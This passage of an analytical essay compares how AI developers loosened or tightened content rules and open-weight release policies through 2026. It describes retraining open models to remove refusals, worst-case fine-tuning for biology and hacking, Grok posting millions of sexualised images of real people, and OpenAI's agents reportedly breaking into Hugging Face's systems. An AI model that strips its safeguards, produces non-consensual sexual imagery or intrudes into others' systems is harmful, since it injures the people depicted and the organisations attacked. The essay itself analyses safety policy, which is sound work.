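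OpenAI also kept a rule that many of its rivals never had. ChatGPT refused requests to imitate a named living artist, as DALL-E 3 had done since 2023, eWeek pointed out. DALL-E 2 had accepted such requests in 2022, so OpenAI had become stricter while Midjourney, one of its main competitors, continued to allow them. But the rule is narrow. In the same week, ChatGPT users turned millions of photographs into imitations of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is alive. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said its policies prevented images that "directly mimic any living artists' work" (PC Gamer's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model gets image generation update*), but they didn't cover a whole studio's style.

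### Spicy mode, Vibes and Sora 2

xAI went further in August 2025. Its Grok Imagine tool had a "spicy" setting that made sexually suggestive pictures and videos, and a reporter at The Verge got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The other large developers did not add a similar setting to their image tools. In January 2026, after users had undressed photographs of real people, xAI itself restricted the editing of such photographs.

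Google and Meta were competing over video in other ways. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, added sound and speech to realistic clips. After TIME used it to make convincing footage of riots and election fraud, Google said it would add a visible watermark. In September Meta opened Vibes, an endless feed of AI-made videos, and five days later OpenAI launched its Sora app with a new model, Sora 2. Meta and OpenAI were racing to establish a product, but Vibes doesn't seem to have had looser content rules for OpenAI to copy.

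Sora 2 did not let users make videos of a living public figure unless that person had recorded permission, but it allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners objected. Users soon made videos with characters from SpongeBob SquarePants, Pokémon and Grand Theft Auto (Világgazdaság's *Hadat üzentek a hollywoodi sztárok a mesterséges intelligenciának* (2026)).

On 3 October, three days after the launch, Altman promised copyright owners control closer to an opt-in. *Seedance 2.0 Sparks MPAA Backlash Over Alleged Widespread Copyright Violations* says OpenAI's protections followed a warning from the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios. But the association's public statement came on 6 October, after Altman's promise, so OpenAI must have been reacting to earlier complaints or expecting trouble. In December Disney agreed to let Sora use its characters for three years,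 and a company hoping for that sort of deal has a good reason not to offer the characters without a licence first.

The rule for living people moved in the other direction. At launch, Sora refused uploaded pictures of realistic people. By March 2026, users could animate such pictures if they stated that everyone shown had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. OpenAI had made a similar change to its rules on faces in 2022, replacing a ban that its software enforced with a promise from the user that it could rarely check. Rivals didn't have to compete with the new Sora rule for long, because Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026 (OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026)).

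ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, repeated the copyright experiment in February 2026 with a video model called Seedance 2.0. The model was available only in China at first (Ortutay, 2026, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok's new tool is at the gates*), but its videos of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely. Disney accused ByteDance of supplying the model with a pirated library of Disney characters, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards (Blaze Media, *Hollywood lawyers up against Chinese AI 'slop'*). The next version, Seedance 2.5, blocked many attempts to copy Hollywood films (WorldPing, *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*).

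ByteDance can hardly have been matching OpenAI's rule, which OpenAI had abandoned four months earlier.

### How the companies compared by late 2026

The table combines written rules with what the products have done in practice. Some entries date from 2024 or 2025, and companies often adjust a filter without announcing it.

| | Adult public figures | Living artists' styles | Sexual content | Children | Copyrighted characters |
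|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Allowed since 2025 unless they opt out | Refuses named living artists | Blocks it | Barred edits of realistic photos of children in 2025 | Gave owners control in Sora from October 2025 |
| Google | Refused realistic ones in 2024, looser from 2025 | No ban on names known | Bans pornography | Refused all pictures of minors in Gemini in 2024 | Disney sent a legal demand in December 2025 |
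| xAI | Allowed since 2024 | No ban on names known | Allows some adult content, but not pornographic images of real people | Bans sexualised images | Few limits in Grok-2 |
| Midjourney | Allows most, but bans sexualised images of them | Allowed | Bans it | Bans sexualised images | Relies on notices from owners |
| Meta | Lets users draw on public adult Instagram accounts unless the owner opts out | No ban on names known | Bans it | Excludes accounts of under-18s | No separate rule known |

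Public figures are the one category in which OpenAI and Google clearly moved towards xAI, though both remained somewhat stricter. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits users from editing pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) also states that political and sexual deepfakes of real people break the company's rules.

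This category passes the early parts of the four-part test, but xAI still allows pictures of public figures, so the verdict is again "not shown".

xAI remained the exception on sexual content. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, which suggests OpenAI saw some demand for it. But OpenAI's 2026 image tests still counted sexual pictures as violations.

Meta may have set a new low in protection for ordinary people. Its Muse Image tool, released in July 2026, lets users make pictures from photographs in any adult's public Instagram account unless the owner has opted out. Creative Artists Agency, whose clients include Tom Cruise, wanted Meta to ask for permission first. Meta replied that it had built in strong controls from the start and that opting out was simple (IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Vs Zuckerberg*). OpenAI had used an opt-out for public figures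 a year earlier, but Meta applied one to millions of ordinary people. Its closest competitors don't have a comparable collection of personal photographs, so they would find this rule hard to copy.

Midjourney has been the clearest test of whether rivals follow the most permissive company on copyright. After Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, Midjourney said it couldn't actively police tens of millions of users and relied on copyright owners to report problems (Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*). The studios replied that Midjourney already blocked other kinds of content and could block their characters too (LiFO's *Το Midjourney ζητά από το Χόλιγουντ να αποκαλύψει πώς χρησιμοποιεί το ίδιο*).

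VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI output for copyright infringement, compared 15 popular models in the autumn of 2026. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* reports that Midjourney's version 8.1 reproduced Hollywood studios' characters most often. In 37 percent of text prompts, it also put characters into scenes that could damage a brand, such as those with violence or drugs. Seedance 2.5 had improved markedly after the studios' legal demands. All 15 models, including Google's Nano Banana, produced a protected character at least once when the user hadn't named one. VN.ai sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in finding it everywhere, but that wouldn't explain the differences it found between companies.

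OpenAI and ByteDance therefore tightened their rules while Midjourney stayed loose.

### Why refusal rates are hard to compare

A good test of the ratchet would be to send the same prompts to the same companies' models every few months and count the refusals. VN.ai's study covers only one point in time, but VN.ai calls the report quarterly, so later editions may show a trend. OpenAI's figures cover several models but don't form a time series.

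OpenAI tested Images 2.0, released in April 2026, with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In its standard mode, the model made 685 such images and the filters caught all but 27, leaving an unsafe result for about 0.9 percent of the prompts. The later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives Images 2.0 an unsafe rate of 1.64 percent, nearly twice as high. The increase probably reflects different prompts or grading rather than a decline in the model. Such differences in testing can change the rate by more than a new model does.

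The comparison within that later test is fairer. The main version of Images 2.5 had an unsafe rate of 1.09 percent. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07 percent to 0.52. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, so the fall was probably from four images to one. OpenAI says that none of the differences in unsafe images was statistically significant. The results give no sign that the company was letting its filters weaken, but they can't establish that the filters improved.

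A looser rule can also make a model look safer. Suppose a generator produces 50 forbidden pictures from 1,000 test prompts, and the company then decides to permit 30 of them. The unsafe rate falls from 5 percent to 2 percent, although the pictures are the same. OpenAI began allowing pictures of public figures in 2025, so a picture of a politician that would have been a failure for DALL-E 3 now counted as a success.

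The 2025 card reported wrongful refusals as well as unsafe images. On prompts meant to resemble real use, ChatGPT wrongly refused fewer than 1 percent of acceptable requests. Neither 2026 card gives an equivalent figure, so outsiders can't tell whether wrongful refusals have become more or less common.

### Competition, politics or better filters?

The Decoder suggested in 2025 that xAI's looser rules might be pressuring OpenAI to keep pace. Jang's post does not mention competitors, but that proves little, since a company has good reason to describe a change as a matter of principle. However, the change came seven months after xAI released Grok-2, and much longer after Stable Diffusion became available, which makes it less likely that lost customers were the main cause.

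American politics changed shortly before OpenAI relaxed its image rules in March 2025. Trump had returned to office in January, when many Republicans were accusing AI companies of censorship. In February OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to put more weight on intellectual freedom. In mid-March Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked OpenAI, Google and other companies for records of any pressure from the Biden administration to censor AI. The rules that OpenAI relaxed that month covered politicians, offensive content and hateful symbols, which are common subjects of arguments about censorship.

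Competition with Grok-2 predicts much the same list, so the events of March 2025 can't separate the two explanations. Spicy mode is a better test. After August 2025, xAI's most distinctive feature was sexual content, which many users wanted. A company that simply matched its loosest competitor would have allowed it too, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Midjourney kept their bans on such pictures. Better filters don't explain this pattern on their own either, because they could have made it safer to permit sexual images of invented adults, just as they made it safer to permit satire.

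The law explains more of the difference. In the United States, free-speech protections make it hard for a politician to stop a satirical picture. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a case over 100 works could cost $15 million before legal fees. Sexual images of real people expose a company to regulators as well as lawsuits, and in January 2026 authorities on three continents took action over such images within one week (Hancock, 2026, *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery*). In the earlier payoff tables, these penalties reduce what a company gains by having the loosest rules.

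Copyright law can't explain every company's rules. American law doesn't protect an artist's general style, yet OpenAI has refused to imitate named living artists since 2023, citing concerns in the creative community. Midjourney faces the same copyright law as OpenAI but has kept its looser practice through more than a year of litigation. Perhaps it fears that blocking copyrighted characters now would weaken its argument that it can't police its users. It also has less other business to protect, and no video app that needs Disney's goodwill.

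Some customers also prefer stricter rules. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026) forbids people who sell AI-made pictures through the company's stock library from using the name of any artist, real person or fictional character in a prompt, which is stricter than anything in the table. The buyers are often businesses that could be sued over a picture in an advertisement, so they are paying partly for Adobe's strictness, and a looser rival isn't offering them a better product.

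## Whether one open-weight release removes the reason for others to hold back

A developer that has published a model's weights can't change what people do with them, whereas Midjourney could change its copyright rules tomorrow because it runs its image generator on its own servers. So if anyone can already download a dangerous ability for free, a second company seems to protect nobody by withholding the same ability. But this argument applies only to abilities that open models already have. It gives no reason to publish a stronger model, and the best closed models have stayed several months ahead of open ones.

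### What a developer gives up

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (mid-2026) explains that a developer permanently loses all these options when it publishes the weights. Other people can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

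Retraining can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI retrained its own open model, gpt-oss, until its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open models on hacking tasks, the few refusals hardly slowed the testers.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data ought to be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because there is less for a later user to unlock. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several other biology datasets. But once the researchers had stopped both models from refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had trained without that halving. Halving is a mild form of filtering, so this result doesn't show that more thorough filtering would fail.

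Many users want an open-weight model because nobody can take it back. AISI considers it a benefit that a provider can't alter or discontinue an open model that people have built on. The ChatGPT users who missed GPT-4o in August 2025 had to persuade OpenAI to restore it. If OpenAI had published the weights, those users could have kept using the model.

### From the LLaMA leak to gpt-oss

The industry never had a single standard on publishing weights. Meta released the large language model OPT-175B for non-commercial use in May 2022, and an international research project released BLOOM, a model of similar size, two months later. OpenAI did have its own standard, and published no language model weights for more than five years after GPT-2 in 2019.

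After someone leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, the company tried to get copies taken down, but they kept spreading, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it. The leak didn't oblige Meta to do this, but it probably made an open release easier to defend inside the company. Requiring people to apply for access hadn't contained the first model once many people had the files, and no obvious disaster had followed.

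DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Adler points out that it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first model built for step-by-step reasoning, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, finds that open developers had earlier taken more than a year to reproduce the abilities of GPT-4.

Adler thought R1 posed little specific danger, because DeepSeek had reproduced general reasoning skills and nothing dangerous in itself. Anthropic's leaders were more worried. They said R1 had fewer guardrails against questions about biological weapons than any model they had tested, though it wasn't yet very good at answering them. (As Adler notes, Anthropic has an incentive to say so about a competitor.)

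Eleven days after R1 came out, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. At the end of March he announced that an open-weight model was coming. In June he put it off until later in the summer, and in July he delayed it again for more safety tests, explaining that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 197 days after R1.

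Altman's remark makes it likely that DeepSeek influenced the decision, but there were other influences. Some customers wanted a model they could run on their own machines, and in July 2025 the Trump administration had published a plan encouraging American companies to release open models.

OpenAI also matched its rivals only in part, because its open-weight gpt-oss models were weaker than its best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of general ability, on which the larger gpt-oss model scores about 141. OpenAI's o3, then four months old, scores 147, and GPT-5, launched two days after gpt-oss, scores 150. The 9-point gap between gpt-oss and GPT-5 is slightly larger than the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months. Google similarly offers its open Gemma models alongside its closed Gemini models.

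The four-part test is hard to apply here because DeepSeek can't withdraw R1. The best available substitute is to check whether companies return to closed weights when openness no longer benefits them.

### How OpenAI tested the worst case

OpenAI explained the risk assessment behind its release of gpt-oss in an unusually detailed paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who couldn't build such a model from scratch. Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about a model that people can retrain.

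They trained one version to excel at biology, giving it a web browser, and another to excel at hacking. They then compared both with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the High danger level in its Preparedness Framework, and with three open models: DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and around 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often only by a small margin. But on a new test on fixing laboratory procedures, even the ordinary version of gpt-oss was clearly ahead.

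Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. The version retrained for hacking scored below o3 on every test, and in simulated networks all the models failed completely unless the researchers gave them hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

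The researchers compared a retrained gpt-oss with rivals they hadn't retrained, so they probably overstated how much it added. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but didn't significantly advance what was possible, and that this had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

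OpenAI's case therefore had two parts. The model stayed below the High level, regardless of what other companies had done, and it added little to the open models those companies had already released. Wallace and colleagues write that they gave this second comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have so few ways to intervene afterwards. OpenAI thus based an irreversible decision partly on its rivals' earlier releases, which were also irreversible.

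That baseline can move quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K2 around the day in July when Altman announced the second delay, and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking on 25 July, 11 days before gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss in June as originally scheduled, only the DeepSeek model of the three would have been available for comparison. Kimi K2 was the open model that equalled gpt-oss on the test of practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down. So the risk that gpt-oss seemed to add got smaller during the delay without OpenAI changing the model.

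OpenAI could fairly count Kimi K2, since people could already download it by August. But Moonshot could have used gpt-oss in the same way to justify its next release. Wallace and colleagues recognised that risk could build up this way and advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach High. A company in OpenAI's position could then no longer argue that its model was below High, and could only point to its rivals' models.

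The marginal-risk argument also depends on two models with the same test scores being interchangeable, which they may not be. An open model with no new capabilities may still let many more people use existing ones. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how easy each model is to retrain or run. AISI found that on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

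### Visible reasoning

R1 had a smaller effect on rivals almost immediately. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid this text and showed users a summary. One reason it gave was that rivals could train their own models on the full text. It also wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, which it thought would work only if it didn't train the model to make that reasoning presentable.

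DeepSeek's R1 showed users its full reasoning, and they liked it. In the same Reddit session in which Altman talked about open models, OpenAI said it would show more of its own models' reasoning. On 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release, it began giving ChatGPT users a fuller account of how o3-mini reasoned. This is one of the clearest cases of a company responding to a rival's release, because OpenAI changed a stated policy so quickly and its staff discussed the change in a conversation partly about DeepSeek.

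The match was still incomplete because OpenAI continued to process the reasoning before showing it, to remove unsafe content and simplify the text. OpenAI completed the match with gpt-oss, whose raw reasoning is visible to anyone who runs the model. It did advise developers not to show that reasoning directly to users. It is debatable whether this loosened a safety standard. Readers can now see more of how a model reached its answer, which helps people who study models as well as people who want to copy them.

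### Meta closes its best model

Meta's retreat from open weights suggests that Llama did not set a floor for openness, since Meta should have been the last company to fall below one. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward for the whole industry, and Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. That July he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, its new leading model, without publishing the weights.

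Meta's Muse Spark scores 155 on Epoch AI's index. The best open model released that month with a score on the index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scores just under 152. So Meta had been giving its models away while it trailed the leading American companies, and it stopped when it had something better than rivals could download for free. That looks more like a commercial decision than a change in Meta's views on safety, but the company still returned to closed weights without a law requiring it.

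In August 2026 Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. Meta now had some open models and some closed ones, roughly as OpenAI and Google already did, but it had not returned to its old practice of publishing everything important.

Meta's changes of course are evidence against the idea that a policy of openness is a ratchet. Earlier open releases didn't stop Meta from closing its next model, Muse Spark, even though copies of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 4 remain on other people's computers. Those copies were less of an obstacle than they might seem, because Llama 2 doesn't have Muse Spark's abilities.

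### Did Chinese developers stay open?

Like Meta, Chinese developers seemed to be turning away from open weights in the spring of 2026. Alibaba had already kept its Qwen3-Max model closed in September 2025. Around the start of April it launched Qwen3.6-Plus and another model only as services on its own cloud, and its competitor Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed the change to money. Chinese companies had far less investment than OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Chinese government praised openness without paying for it.

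Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, agreed about the financial pressure but thought closing their models might hurt these companies more than staying open. Free models had won them users around the world, including American start-ups that were unlikely to have chosen an unfamiliar Chinese service. Developers who build on a model also improve it and gain experience with it, which helps the company recruit.

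Events since then have mostly supported her view. DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Pro in late April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. On 3 August Alibaba said it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, the following week, according to Global Times' *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. In November People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open model in the world (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).

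Chinese state media have reason to celebrate such releases, and an announcement doesn't prove that Alibaba followed through. But it is fairly clear that through late 2026 leading Chinese developers were still publishing the weights of language models at or near the top of their ranges. They had not opened all their models, and the best-known Chinese video generators, including Seedance 2.0, were closed.

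Alibaba's return suggests that a floor may exist among Chinese companies. A developer who wants a free model can choose between Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, so a company that closes its best model can quickly lose that developer to a rival. Meta was less exposed to this risk because it could put Muse Spark into apps that billions of people already used. The Chinese companies' own reasons for openness may also change. People's Daily lists hosting, customisation and software agents as ways to earn money from open models. If those don't pay for the next generation of models, the pressure that ChinaTalk described will return.

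Open models also gain defenders. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a satirical Chinese blog post by FuneralAI, claims that after Kimi K3 came out, the US government planned to restrict American companies from using open models. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and the government did not ban K3. The blogger doubts that as many would have spoken up for a closed Chinese model. That seems right, because a company that has built its product on free weights has a direct interest in keeping them legal.

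### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

One Chinese developer briefly held back a model for safety reasons. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in the later stages of training, yet it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting flaws.

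Z.ai spent the two weeks testing the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which required organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with these skills three days after the announcement.

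Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2, a far weaker model, in full. The delay gave the security partners a little time to look for flaws before everyone else could. It couldn't make the published weights much safer, because users can train away whatever refusals Z.ai added. Still, Z.ai acknowledged that some abilities called for a delay, despite strong pressure to publish. If Moonshot or DeepSeek starts to do the same, the norm for releasing open models will be slightly stricter.

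### Four months or seven

The further open models are behind closed ones, the more a closed developer can still achieve by holding back. Epoch AI measured this gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index.

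This is a lenient way to decide when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and an open model needed to win in only 5 percent of those samples. If it also needed the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months. The true gap could be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

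AISI measured hacking ability separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it comes from only a few simulated networks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

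The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In its full assessment, CAISI added that the model was still significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. More recent figures on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page are at the upper end of the range.

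| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | About 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
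| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures in the table do not establish a trend. AISI's figures for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's figures for general ability rose slightly, and the two organisations use different tests. The October figure may reflect a jump by the closed models. AISI measured some of its largest ever improvements in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If we count the October lag back from GLM-5.3's release in August, that model roughly matched the best closed models of January or February, before those improvements. All these measurements predate the report of Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

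### What the lag is worth

Suppose a company has a model stronger than anything people can download. If it publishes the weights, the harm it adds is roughly

extra harm per month × months until another open model catches up

Withholding a model's weights has no benefit when an equally capable open model already exists, unless the two differ in price or ease of use. If open models are five months behind, withholding the weights prevents the harm their release would have caused in those five months, which can be worthwhile even though the delay is temporary. But the case for withholding weakens as open models catch up, and a five-month delay helps little if the eventual harm is catastrophic, because it only postpones that harm.

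The lag is more valuable if people use it to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders need eight months to fix the flaws that a new closed model can find, a ten-month lag gives them two months to spare, but a four-month lag leaves them exposed for four months. Developers can lengthen the window by giving selected defenders early access, as some did in 2026.

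A company that restricts access to its best model may also delay the open versions that would follow, to the extent that open developers learn from closed models' answers. FuneralAI refers to Chinese teams reaching Claude through intermediaries and using its answers to improve their own models. Nobody has published a good estimate of how large this effect is.

Some defenders need the open models themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that can stop one attack could fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a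 hospital can't. They can both be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals don't.

Sometimes a lag behind the frontier gives no protection. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes, but users hadn't yet received them. The fixes revealed the flaws, so the model didn't have to discover them. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it does more to protect against this kind of attack than withholding a stronger model.

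## Standards tightened after they had loosened: sexual images, chatbots for minors and police face recognition

Companies sometimes tighten a loose standard, which they can do for a product they still control but not for published weights. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stepped back from selling face recognition to the police. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and in January 2026 xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from publicly posting images on X that it had edited to undress people. In all three cases, other suppliers continued to offer what these companies had restricted.

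### Nine days of Grok pictures

xAI had been the most permissive large developer on sexual content since it added its "spicy" setting in August 2025. At the end of December, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok's public account to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results for everyone to see. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation.

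Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period gives about three million sexualised images.

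CCDH's figure of three million is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, whether or not Grok had undressed them against their will.

The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Because there were so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives a higher share, 2 percent compared with CCDH's 0.5 percent, but its figure includes everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexual.

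Even the lower total is much larger than earlier ones. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

By 6 January, governments around the world were objecting to the sexualized images Grok was generating (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*). France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil opened investigations, according to TechSpot. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok (Briefly, *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*). Both countries restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards.

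X tightened its rules in steps. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images. Futurism noted that anyone who paid could still undress people in images. On 14 January X barred Grok's account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

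What happened on Grok's own app and website is less clear. Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the new limits didn't apply there. Ofcom, the British media regulator, says xAI did restrict images of real people in revealing clothing there around that time. But Reuters later found Grok still sexualising people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. xAI may have added the restriction shortly after Conger and colleagues wrote, or the restriction may have existed but often failed.

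By October, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had also stopped people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok. This was voluntary in a narrow sense, because a gap in the law on chatbots left Ofcom with no clear legal power over the separate Grok service. But the company acted after talks with Ofcom, which was already investigating X. It also made the change only for British users, whereas a company that had changed its mind about the harm would have had reason to make it everywhere.

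The official investigations moved much more slowly. By October Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law, and the European Commission's case was still open in December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU had assessed Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

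### What became of ChatGPT's adult mode

xAI's large rivals had little to tighten, because they had kept their bans on sexual images. OpenAI was the one preparing to move closer to xAI, though with text. When people criticised Altman's October 2025 plan to allow erotica for verified adults, he replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported.

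OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's "adult mode" twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Critics feared that the feature would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content (Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).

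OpenAI gave two reasons for retreating from its plan. It wanted research on the effects of explicit chats before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), and it was refocusing on other products, the reason it had just given for closing Sora (TechSpot). If the second reason mattered more, the plan could return when OpenAI's priorities change. The Grok scandal may have strengthened the objectors' case, but nobody has shown that it was decisive.

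Either way, OpenAI did not follow its more permissive rival, despite some known demand. Its decision was also easier than withdrawing a popular feature, since no customer had ever used adult mode.

### The first days of the European ban

Before the Grok scandal, politicians had already begun to act against "nudifiers", tools that make clothed people look naked in images. The European Parliament called for action in November 2025, and the British government announced a ban in December (Geo News' *UK banning deepfake AI nudification apps that have 'no reason to exist'*). Outrage over Grok then helped get a ban into the amendments to the EU's AI Act that negotiators agreed on in May 2026.

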